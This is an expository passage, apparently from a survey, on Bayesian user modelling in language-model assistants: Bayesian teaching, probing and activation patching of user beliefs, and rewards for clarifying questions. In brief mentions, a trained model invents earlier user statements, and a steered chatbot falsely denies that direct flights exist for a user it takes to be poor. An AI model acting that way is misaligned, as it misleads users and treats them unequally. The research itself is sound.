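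An explicit posterior can still be wrong. In BED-LLM and REVOIR, the hypotheses, the judgements of fit and the predicted answers all come from a language model. If the model's outputs reflect an assumption that everyone wants the cheapest flight, the posterior will too. The updates also only approximate Bayes' rule. Suppose BED-LLM discards hypotheses that give an observed answer a probability below 0.2, and that two hypotheses, a price-minded traveller and a time-minded one, each start at 0.5. An answer with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.3 under the second would eliminate neither, so both would stay at 0.5, whereas Bayes' rule would raise the price-minded hypothesis to 0.73. REVOIR's ratings can express such differences, but a rating of 8 out of 10 may not correspond to a likelihood of 0.8.

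The main results also depend on simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested less cooperative ones, which answered a fifth of questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR kept most of its advantage. Bose and colleagues found that when their simulated user elaborated on its answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning made up earlier statements by the user, and the simulator responded as if the user had said them.

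In a small study, human annotators read finished conversations from the test of ambiguous questions and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. In six of the disagreements, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users might not correct such mistakes, which would make acting first less valuable than REVOIR estimates.

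Looking only one step ahead causes a different kind of error, because two questions can be useful together when neither is useful alone. Suppose an expensive fast flight is worth booking only if the probability that the traveller must attend a meeting in person is above 0.6. The traveller has a meeting with probability 0.5 and, independently, would be unable to join one by phone with probability 0.5. The probability that they must attend in person is therefore 0.25, and a "yes" to either question raises it only to 0.5. REVOIR would assign no value to either question, although two "yes" answers would raise the probability to 1 and change the booking.

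Imagining answers and drafts also takes computation. On the ambiguous questions, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, four to eight times as many as the ordinary agent's 2,600. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat this computation as negligible compared with the user's time and leave it out of the reward. That is easier to justify for a non-refundable ticket than for a question about an old film, where the user could read a second answer in a few seconds.

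## Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian assistant

A scaffold does the updating outside an unchanged language model, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's parameters in the hope that it will learn to update on its own. Qiu and colleagues tried fine-tuning on their flight task. In this task, an assistant watches a user choose among three flights in each of five rounds, and most off-the-shelf models learn little or nothing. They call their method Bayesian teaching.

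### Two teachers

Qiu and colleagues generated 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each of the 624 simulated users. In each round, an assistant recommended a flight and the user said whether it was the right one. They fine-tuned three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to predict the next word of these conversations, as in pretraining. Only the assistant's words counted towards the training objective, so the models learned to make recommendations rather than imitate users. The conversations never mentioned a prior or a posterior. Training took about an hour per model on four specialised chips.

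In Bayesian teaching, the recommendations in these conversations come from the Bayesian Assistant, the program that computes the exact posterior. Its first recommendation is a guess, because under a uniform prior the possible likes and dislikes cancel out and all three flights have the same expected utility. Its recommendations improve as it sees more evidence, but many are wrong, and Qiu and colleagues kept the wrong ones in the training data. They expected a model trained on them to learn to stay uncertain and adjust gradually.

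The comparison method, oracle teaching, uses an assistant that knows the user's preferences and always recommends the flight the user will choose. This is closer to the usual practice of fine-tuning on correct answers.

The table gives each model's accuracy on new sets of flights after one round and after five. For comparison, the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rises from 58 to 81 per cent.

| Model | No fine-tuning (%) | Oracle teaching (%) | Bayesian teaching (%) |
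|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37, then 37 | 50, then 61 | 57, then 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36, then 38 | 48, then 62 | 57, then 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37, then 37 | 43, then 53 | 55, then 68 |

After Bayesian teaching, all three small models did better than Llama 3 70B, the best off-the-shelf model in the study, which reached 58 per cent. Oracle teaching also produced much of this improvement. Gemma gained 24 points from it, compared with 39 from Bayesian teaching. Both methods teach a model that earlier rounds matter for later ones, but Bayesian teaching adds 13 to 15 points more than oracle teaching.

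The models also became more Bayesian in other ways. Their recommendations matched the Bayesian Assistant's about 80 per cent of the time. Gemma had ignored how informative the user's choices were, but after training it learned more from more informative choices. This effect was stronger after Bayesian teaching than after oracle teaching. When choices were very informative, Gemma's learning levelled off while the Bayesian Assistant's kept increasing, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that Gemma only approximates Bayes' rule. Gemma was also no longer less accurate for users whose preferences were far from its own prior.

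### Why guesses might teach better than right answers

A teacher who is often wrong does better than one who is always right, perhaps because the right answer often depends on something the learner can't see.

In the earlier example, a traveller who has chosen a cheap flight once will choose a cheap one next time with probability 0.66. In 100 conversations that begin this way, an oracle teacher would recommend the cheap flight about 66 times and the fast one about 34 times. The learner cannot tell these conversations apart, so the fast-flight recommendations look like noise. A Bayesian teacher would recommend the cheap flight all 100 times. Both sets of conversations support the same policy, but the Bayesian teacher's set is easier to learn from. In the flight task, the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations were wrong about 40 per cent of the time, averaged over the five rounds. From the second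 round on, whenever it was wrong, the oracle had recommended a flight the evidence did not favour.

If this explanation is correct, oracle teaching should match Bayesian teaching given enough data. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that a learner with unlimited examples of users' true choices would arrive at the Bayesian probabilities. Qiu and colleagues report that more training conversations brought no significant improvement, but they do not give separate results for the two teachers, so this prediction remains untested.

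They did test two other explanations, both on Gemma. One was that wrong answers of any kind help by preventing the model from memorising its training data. When they replaced 40 per cent of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong ones, Gemma's final accuracy fell from 61 to 45 per cent. The test was somewhat harsh, because the Bayesian Assistant makes most of its mistakes in early rounds, while the random errors also affected later rounds, where there is most to learn. Still, it rules out the idea that mistakes help regardless of their content.

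The other explanation was that the Bayesian Assistant passed on useful knowledge about the users, because its uniform prior matched the simulated users exactly. To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on two versions with wrong priors. One used the preferences Gemma had expected users to have, and the other used the opposite preferences. Gemma's final accuracy was 71 per cent with the first and 66 per cent with the second, compared with 76 per cent with the uniform prior. A correct prior helps, but even training on an assistant with a badly wrong prior worked better than training on the oracle.

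### What the models say about their users

Qiu and colleagues also asked the models about the user's preferences, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They applied the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule to each model's probabilities for the five answers to get a recommendation. The table compares these recommendations with the models' own after five rounds.

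| Model | Teacher | Accuracy of model's own recommendation (%) | Accuracy of recommendation from stated beliefs (%) | How often the two match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | none | 37 | 48 | 46 |
| Gemma | oracle | 61 | 64 | 76 |
| Gemma | Bayesian | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| Llama | none | 38 | 47 | 32 |
| Llama | oracle | 62 | 66 | 77 |
| Llama | Bayesian | 75 | 72 | 81 |
| Qwen | none | 37 | 34 | 21 |
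| Qwen | oracle | 53 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen | Bayesian | 68 | 36 | 35 |

Before fine-tuning, Gemma and Llama stated beliefs that were better than their recommendations, so part of their problem was failing to act well on what they had inferred. In another test that supports this, Qiu and colleagues put the Bayesian Assistant's posterior into the prompt, and the original Gemma still recommended the right flight only 38 per cent of the time.

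Fine-tuning made Gemma's and Llama's recommendations more consistent with their stated beliefs about what the user wants, although the training conversations contained only recommendations. Qwen's recommendations improved by 31 points, but its stated beliefs remained barely better than chance. A model can therefore learn to choose well for a user without learning to report what the user wants.

A model can also learn to state a user's preferences without learning to recommend accordingly. Qiu and colleagues trained another copy of Gemma only to state the preferences that the Bayesian Assistant considered most probable. Recommendations calculated from its stated beliefs were 79 per cent accurate, but the recommendations it made itself were only 55 per cent accurate. When they trained Gemma to make recommendations as well, the two figures were 79 and 78 per cent, close to the Bayesian Assistant's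 81.

### Hotels and web shopping

A model that had learned to update in general should also do better on tasks outside its training data. Qiu and colleagues first varied the number of features describing each flight from two to eight, adding details such as baggage allowance. Bayesian teaching remained well ahead of oracle teaching. They then tested the models on hotels, described by distance, price, rating and amenities, and on the web-shopping task with real products.

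| Task | Model | No fine-tuning (%) | Oracle teaching on flights (%) | Bayesian teaching on flights (%) | Training on the shopping task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 | – |
| Hotels | Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 | – |
| Hotels | Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 | – |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping | Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Shopping | Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

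The shopping results are more interesting than the hotel results, because the hotel task is just the flight task with different labels. Shoppers want things like a memory-foam mattress or gluten-free food, and computing a posterior would require a complete list of such wants, which nobody has. Van Steenkiste and Linzen, two of the study's co-authors, write that the results suggest language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference".

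The evidence for this is mixed. For Gemma and Llama, Bayesian teaching on flights improved shopping recommendations significantly more than oracle teaching did. For Qwen, the two methods differed by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant, and oracle teaching alone improved recommendations by 23 points. Qwen may mainly have learned to use feedback from earlier rounds, which helps in any task with this format. All three models did 11 to 12 points worse than copies trained directly on shopping.

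### Users who contradict themselves

The results were weaker with the 500 people who chose flights for themselves. The fine-tuned models improved from round to round, and Bayesian teaching was consistently better than oracle teaching. But the off-the-shelf models started with good guesses about what people like, and only some of the Bayesian-taught models did better than them. None came near the accuracy it reached with simulated users.

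One reason is that people often chose against their own stated tastes. About 40 per cent of the data came from people whose choices matched those tastes in at least four rounds out of five. All the assistants were more accurate for these people, and Bayesian-taught Gemma had a larger lead over the original model.

Inconsistent choices hurt the Bayesian Assistant even more. Its user model assumes that people never make mistakes, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the user's true preference. In a later study of the same task, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced some of the simulated user's choices with random ones. One random choice lowered the Bayesian Assistant's final accuracy from 81 to 68 per cent, and three lowered it to 42 per cent.

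Bayesian-taught Gemma outperformed the Bayesian assistant it was trained to imitate when simulated users chose inconsistently between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the Bayesian-taught models also outperformed that assistant with real people. Qiu and colleagues regard this as an advantage of language models over symbolic programs. At least part of the advantage is specific to this program, because it discards a preference after one surprising choice, which a Bayesian assistant that allowed for mistakes would not do.

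### Four requirements

These results cover only what the models do and say, so they don't show whether Bayesian teaching gave the models something like a posterior or just a set of habits that lead to similar recommendations. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, by Tsvilodub and colleagues, examines the internals of the networks that Qiu and colleagues trained, mainly Gemma. It sets four increasingly strict requirements.

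| Requirement | Measure | Oracle-taught Gemma | Bayesian-taught Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act like a Bayesian | share of recommendations that match the Bayesian Assistant's | 0.69 (met) | 0.84 (met) |
| Represent Bayesian beliefs | error in the belief read from the network (lower is better) | 0.40 (met) | 0.25 (met) |
| Act on those beliefs | accuracy after researchers inject a new belief (0.5 for a model that never changes its recommendation) | 0.52 (not met) | 0.77 (partly met) |
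| Compute the choice from the beliefs | accuracy gained when an exact calculator makes the choice instead (lower is better) | 0.09 (not met) | 0.02 (partly met) |

The first requirement is the behavioural claim from earlier, the second is the encoding claim, and the last two split the causal claim in two. The original Gemma met none of the four requirements.

Bayesian-taught Gemma also made the kind of mistakes one would expect from an approximate Bayesian. The order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to its accuracy. When it disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's second-ranked flight an average probability of 52 per cent and the last-ranked flight 17 per cent. For oracle-taught Gemma, these figures were 48 and 26 per cent. Bayesian-taught Gemma's uncertainty about which flight to recommend also correlated more strongly with the Bayesian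 Assistant's (0.61, compared with 0.30 for oracle-taught Gemma).

### Reading a belief from the network

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate some quantity, such as how much the user cares about price. Researchers choose the weights using conversations in which they know the quantity, then test the probe on other conversations. A weighted sum is a simple calculation, so an accurate estimate suggests that the network has already done most of the computation needed to infer the quantity.

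Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to recover the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities for each possible strength of preference. The error in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those probabilities and the probe's estimate after four rounds. Giving every strength the same probability would produce an error of about 0.66. In both fine-tuned versions of Gemma, the probabilities became recoverable between layers 15 and 25 of 42.

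Like the untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues, the original Gemma is an important comparison because a probe may calculate the posterior itself instead of reading it from the network. Probes on the original Gemma, which processed the same conversations, did little better than assigning equal probabilities. Fine-tuning must therefore have made the beliefs easier to read.

The probes recovered less than a full posterior because they read each feature separately. Suppose a user picks a flight that is cheaper but longer than the alternatives. The user may care strongly about price or may like long flights, and the Bayesian Assistant tracks how these possibilities depend on each other. Separate estimates for each feature lose this connection. They are enough to choose the next flight, because a flight's expected utility depends only on the average weight of each feature. But they are not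 enough to update correctly on the user's next choice.

### Injecting a different belief

A network can contain a belief without using it. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a hint of this. When the beliefs they read from a conversation were more accurate, the model's choices in that conversation did not tend to follow the Bayesian Assistant's more closely.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses what it contains. Researchers take activations from one conversation, insert them into another and see whether the output changes as predicted. For a belief such as "this user prefers short flights", Tsvilodub and colleagues selected the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant believed this most strongly. They averaged the model's activations over those conversations to get a typical pattern v. Then, while the model processed a new conversation, they changed its activations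 h to

h′ = 0.5 · h + 0.5 · v.

They did this in eight neighbouring layers, from the user's feedback in the fourth round to 32 tokens later. They also gave the Bayesian Assistant the new belief to find out what the model should now recommend. The recommendation should have changed in 31 to 38 per cent of conversations, depending on the belief, and stayed the same in the rest. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's success rates in these two groups.

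Bayesian-taught Gemma scored 0.77. Inserting random numbers of the same overall size hardly affected its recommendations, so the disturbance alone can't explain the result. When the injected belief should have changed the recommendation and did, the new recommendation was correct 83 to 85 per cent of the time. In most failures, the model kept its old recommendation. Injecting a belief had no effect in the highest layers, where probes could still read the belief, which confirms that the network doesn't necessarily use a belief that probes can read.

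Oracle-taught Gemma scored 0.52 (0.54 in the study's more detailed results), so its own beliefs seemed to have almost no influence on its recommendations. But Tsvilodub and colleagues had chosen the layers and tokens that worked best for Bayesian-taught Gemma, and oracle-taught Gemma might use its beliefs elsewhere. Oracle-taught Gemma also scored higher, at 0.61, when they injected the typical pattern from Bayesian-taught Gemma, though this closed only part of the gap between the two models.

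The 0.77 is also hard to interpret because conversations that strongly support the belief that a user likes short flights are ones in which the user has often picked short flights. The injected pattern might therefore be a summary of past choices rather than a posterior, and the network might compute its recommendation from that summary.

Another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, which restricted the parts of the conversation the model could use, makes this more plausible. In theory, a Bayesian assistant can update its belief after each round and then discard that round's feedback. When each recommendation could use only the most recent feedback, as this theory would allow, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When the last recommendation could use the evidence from every round, but the model could not build up its belief from one round to the next, agreement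 fell only to 0.68. Gemma seems to go back over most of the conversation each time it makes a recommendation, although both restrictions lowered agreement.

### Calculating the choice exactly

To test the last requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the beliefs they had extracted with probes to a program that calculates expected utility exactly. If a model makes poor use of its beliefs, the program should make better recommendations from them. The program raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 0.84 to 0.86 for Bayesian-taught Gemma, but from 0.69 to 0.78 for oracle-taught Gemma. Training on right answers had therefore taught Gemma more about users than it used in its recommendations.

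Bayesian-taught Gemma makes nearly the best recommendations possible given its beliefs, so most of its remaining disagreement with the Bayesian Assistant comes from those beliefs or from errors in the probes used to measure them. Tsvilodub and colleagues nevertheless call the result only a partial success. Injecting beliefs did not always change the recommendation, and the calculator tests the step from belief to choice from outside the network, so it doesn't show how the network performs that step.

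Llama's results resembled Gemma's, but injecting beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama. In Qwen, it had almost no effect, and the exact calculator improved the recommendations about equally after Bayesian teaching (0.07) and oracle teaching (0.06). This agrees with the earlier finding that Qwen's stated beliefs did not improve. Bayesian teaching improved Qwen's recommendations, but there is little evidence that it did so by giving Qwen a belief that controls them.

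### What ordinary chat models encode about their users

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about users in Llama 2 Chat 13B, a chat model that had no Bayesian teaching. They had language models play users of a certain age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes to identify these attributes from the chat model's activations. The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. A dashboard beside the chat window showed users what the probes had found and let them change it.

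Changing an attribute affected the chatbot's answers. Chen and colleagues asked 30 questions per attribute and pushed the activations towards opposite values, such as high and low socioeconomic status. With the probes that worked best, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the values at least 93 per cent of the time. In one case, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After Chen and colleagues pushed the activations towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

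The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same attributes from the wording of the conversations, using only counts of words and short strings of letters, and was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The probes might therefore have detected how the invented users talked, rather than anything the model had inferred about them. The model may still represent its user, and this result doesn't weaken the evidence from the experiments in which changing the activations changed the answers.

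Attributes are harder to read when users don't make them obvious. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on conversation histories from two datasets, using small Gemma and Llama models. The probes generally beat simple guessing, but only in some of the later layers. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) had trained its probes on users' self-introductions and included a "no information" answer. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes of this type on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 when users stated their attributes, but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

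Holmov and colleagues started from the model's beliefs about the user instead of facts about the user. After a conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded its probability for each answer. They then trained a small program to compress the activations from the conversation into 128 numbers and insert them into a copy of the model that had not been given the conversation. Training continued until the copy gave similar probabilities for the same answers, so the 128 numbers had to encode the model's beliefs about the user.

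Changing these numbers in Llama 3.1 8B switched its multiple-choice answer about the user to the target answer in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for changing the ordinary activations by the same amount and 13 per cent for a random change. The method was not very precise, since answers about other attributes also changed 37 per cent of the time. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing the model's estimate of the user's intentions changed whether it refused a harmful request, even when the wording of the request stayed the same.

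These studies give good evidence that chat models encode information about their users and that this information affects their answers. But an encoded attribute is not a posterior over θ. Travellers with low incomes are more likely to be price-minded, but some are not, so an assistant has to combine the attribute with what the traveller chooses. A posterior also has to assign the right probabilities and change them by the right amount with each new piece of evidence. Holmov and colleagues obtain probabilities, but they compare them with the model's own answers, not with the probabilities Bayes' rule would give. The percentage on Chen and colleagues' dashboard comes from a probe and has the same limitation.

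The Hawaii example shows another difference. A Bayesian assistant's beliefs about the user should affect which option it recommends, not which options it says are available. If it thought a traveller had little money, it might recommend a connecting flight, but it would not change its mind about whether direct flights exist.

### How far the results extend

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned now-old models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and left open whether larger models or models trained to reason would benefit from Bayesian teaching. Reasoning models might need it less, since some can calculate a posterior when the prompt sets out the problem. They might still benefit from learning to treat a user's choices as evidence without being told to. Tsvilodub and colleagues studied the same fine-tuned models on the same task, and two of these researchers had worked on the original study, so the results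 are not an independent replication.

The method also needs a teacher that can calculate the posterior, which is possible only when someone can list the preferences a user might have. Going from four features to eight raises the number of possible users from 624 to 390,624. No such list exists for someone who asks for help with a report or a difficult email. Bayesian teaching could still help with such requests if what a model learns from the flight task carries over to them, but Qiu and colleagues tested only one task of this more open kind, web shopping.

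Even there, the assistant only had to choose from a few options. The training conversations contain no clarifying questions because the flight task forbids them. A model that imitated the Bayesian Assistant perfectly would make good guesses about which flight a traveller wants, but it would not have learned when to ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

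## Training models to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that human ratings of single replies may discourage clarifying questions, because a question seems to delay work that a full reply based on a guess appears to finish. Several training methods instead reward a question according to how much the user's answer helps.

### Scoring a question by what follows

Suppose 60 per cent of travellers care most about price and the rest care most about time. The right booking is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question reduces the value to the traveller by 0.2. Raters who see only the first reply give a cheap booking 0.6 on average, because it suits 60 per cent of travellers. Suppose they give 0.3 to a reply that asks a question, because asking is sensible but doesn't book anything.

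The alternative is to simulate the rest of the conversation and score the outcome. A simulated traveller answers the assistant's question, the assistant books a flight, and the score is the value of that booking minus the traveller's trouble in answering.

| First reply | Score when raters see only this reply | Score after the answer and the booking |
|---|---|---|
| books the cheap flight | 0.6 | 0.6 |
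| asks whether price or time matters more | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| asks whether the traveller wants a meal | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The first method ranks booking at once highest, and ranks the useful question, about price and time, no higher than the useless one, about meals. The second ranks the question about price and time first and the one about meals last.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025), Zhang, Knox and Choi use simulated users to train a model to ask clarifying questions. As *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, each simulated user has a different interpretation of an ambiguous question and answers the candidate clarifying questions. The method prefers the candidate whose answers best help the model recover each user's interpretation. The model trains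 on these preferences, which show which of two questions is better but not by how much.

An earlier method, STaR-GATE (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), has a model hold whole conversations with simulated users, then fine-tunes it on the conversations that make an ideal response most probable. CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) also simulates future conversations, but its reward combines task success, efficiency and engagement. The efficiency term accounts for the user's effort, but the engagement term could reward a pleasant question even when the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does.

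### Rewarding the information gained

A score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question helped. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward each question separately. They add a small language model, the clarifier, to an agent that handles simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. After each of the agent's actions, the clarifier either asks the user something or stays silent. Its reward for a question is

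R = [log P(G* | x, Q, A) − log P(G* | x)] ÷ L,

where G* is the user's true goal written out in L tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. This is the information gain from the flight test, divided by the length of the goal. If an answer raised the probability of the true goal from 0.50 to 0.73, the gain would be about half a bit before dividing. A misleading answer that lowered it to 0.22 would earn about −1.2 bits. Silence earns zero.

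Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on the shop tasks, then paired it with five different agents. Average success on shop and airline tasks rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with about 1.2 questions per task. With one of these agents, they also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. Success with this reward was 13.2 per cent, compared with 17.8 with the information reward and 15.4 with no clarifier. The difference between the two rewards is uncertain because it came entirely from the 50 airline tasks, but it fits the argument that rewarding questions for how good they look is a poor way to teach a model to ask.

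*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, which combines three rewards for question answering. The first depends on the accuracy of the final answer. The second, given for each question the model asks the user, compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation. The third adds 0.3 if the model asks about a query that annotators labelled ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one.

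In one example, a user wanted to know a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", received nothing helpful, and gave the wrong amount. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

Li and colleagues removed rewards from the training of the 7-billion-parameter version and tested the resulting models on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. They measured accuracy as word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

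| Rewards in training | Accuracy | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Asked when clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| final answer | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| final answer and information | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| final answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| all three | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |

The first row shows that rewarding the end of a conversation may not be enough to teach a model to ask questions. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model tries, and this model never asked anything after supervised fine-tuning. The ambiguity bonus corrects this by penalising the model when it doesn't ask about an ambiguous query.

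But the bonus depends on a label, so it also replaces the judgement a Bayesian assistant would have to make about how likely each interpretation is and how much a mistake would matter. Only about 16 per cent of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the last row, around three fifths of the conversations in which CIGAsk asked something would have begun with a clear query.

The two information rewards also use different probabilities. Deng and colleagues take them from the clarifier itself, so they change as it trains, while Li and colleagues take them from a frozen copy of their model. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained instead, accuracy fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23 per cent of ambiguous queries. Deng and colleagues saw no such collapse, so it may depend on other details of the training.

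### When more questions stop helping

Software repair gives a clear measure of whether asking questions helps, because a program can test the result. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports and gave them to a coding agent. On 700 incomplete reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. Missing details about the error seemed to reduce success the most, though the estimates for different kinds of information overlapped.

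They then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that asks all its questions before the agent starts. Running the coding agent to score every set of questions would have taken too much computation, so they used four substitutes. The reward is the average of:

- the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer;
- the share that aren't generic or repetitive;
- the share that the user can answer, judged by whether the full report contains the answer;
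- the average importance of the information requested, estimated from the earlier experiment.

They tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports, with answers that came from the full reports.

| Source of the questions | Reports resolved (%) | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4 | 2.5 |
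| CLARITI without the reward for important information | 32.0 | 2.2 |
| none, but the agent sees the full report | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three reports, so the two did about equally well, but they differed much more in how many questions they asked. When a user reported a bug that added spaces to PDF files, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example and software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", an internal detail of the typesetting program that the user was unlikely to know.

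Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked more questions, success levelled off while the share of answerable questions fell. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the maximum number of questions. Success rose from about 15 per cent to over 21 per cent at moderate limits, then levelled off or declined.

An ideal Bayesian would never expect to do worse after receiving free information, because it could ignore it. If asking extra questions makes an agent less successful, it must be handling the exchange badly. Both studies suggest that irrelevant exchanges distract the agent.

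Deng and colleagues' clarifier can learn to stay silent because useless exchanges lower the probability that the language model gives to the true goal. For an exact Bayesian with a correct user model, expected information gain is never negative, so a reward of zero for silence would never make silence better than a question. The clarifier is therefore learning to avoid exchanges that worsen the model's estimate of the goal. Sparing the user trouble may require a different number of questions, and to learn that, the clarifier would need a separate penalty for taking the user's time.

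### Hiding part of a complete request

Another way to create training data is to start with a full description of what a person wants and hide parts of it. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) did this with written profiles of people's tastes in films. Gemini 2.0 sorted each profile from general tastes to specific ones and wrote questions that would reveal them. The researchers then removed the answers one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. Each step produced a training example with the remaining profile as input and the question about the answer just removed as output.

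They fine-tuned Gemma 7B on these examples, without any reward. The model then questioned a simulated user and built a profile from the answers. Fine-tuning raised the profile's similarity to the true one from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The model learned to ask first about genres and decades, then about directors, and then about details such as special effects.

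That order makes the conversation natural, but it is based on Gemini's classification of what is general. A Bayesian would skip the question about genre if every available film were a comedy. This training would not teach the model to do so, because the examples include no films to choose between.

Pranav M R and colleagues also hid details, but rewarded the model for recovering them. They started with long descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one. The researchers hid between 1 and 15 details, favouring important ones, and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary request for an image. In one case, the request mentioned a yellow caution sign but not the black horse and buggy on it.

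The assistant, Qwen3-8B, put questions to a simulated user who knew the full description. It then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this final description contained:

u = Σ wᵢ · χᵢ(y) ÷ Σ wᵢ.

The sums run over the hidden details. The final description is y, and χᵢ(y) is 1 if it contains detail i and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ can represent the importance of detail i, but every weight was 1 during training.

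This reward is closely related to the value of information. A question's value is the difference between the outcome the assistant can expect with the answer and the outcome it can expect without it. Adding these values up over a conversation cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the final outcome minus what the assistant could have achieved from the request alone. The questions don't change that baseline, so if the assistant makes good use of what it learns, maximising the final outcome also maximises the total value of its questions.

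The assistant held 32 conversations about each request, and training reinforced its behaviour in those that scored above the average for that request. This gave questions less credit for details the assistant could have guessed.

Pranav M R and colleagues tested the untrained and trained models on 78 new requests, allowing one question for each hidden detail. The untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the details and the trained model 78.2 per cent. Without questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 per cent. Training had therefore improved how the model got information from the user, not how well it guessed.

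The model had not learned when to stop. During training, either the program fixed the number of questions or the simulated user cut them short, and questions carried no penalty. When the trained model could decide when to stop, it usually asked fewer questions and recovered fewer details. A second copy, trained with impatient users who stopped answering at unpredictable times, recovered 65.9 per cent of the details from such users, compared with 69.1 per cent for the copy trained with patient users, even though its training could have taught it to ask its most valuable questions first. One possible reason is that the reward counted every detail equally, which gave the model little incentive to ask about the horse and buggy before a tree in the background.

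### A test with people

Most evidence about models trained to ask questions comes from simulated users. Pranav M R and colleagues also ran a preregistered study with people, and analyzed 456 sessions from 76 participants. They relaxed one planned time limit for excluding data, which affected three participants.

Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this three times with the untrained Qwen3-8B and three times with the copy trained on patient users, in random order. A program measured the cosine similarity of the results to the original photograph and its full description, with 1 being the closest possible match.

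| Average per session | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time (seconds) | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gains measure how much closer the result came to the original after the model asked questions. Training roughly doubled these gains, but they were very small to begin with. The extra improvement in the image was less than 0.01, and the study didn't establish whether people would notice it or be more satisfied.

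Pranav M R and colleagues compared sessions with the same photograph and number of answers, which made their main estimates larger than the unadjusted ones. The trained model's advantage was 0.0337 for descriptions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0159 to 0.0515) and 0.0141 for images (0.0045 to 0.0237). These estimates describe the benefit for a given number of answers, but they are harder to interpret as effects of training because participants chose how many questions to answer after seeing what the assistant asked. The advantage was also statistically significant without the adjustment.

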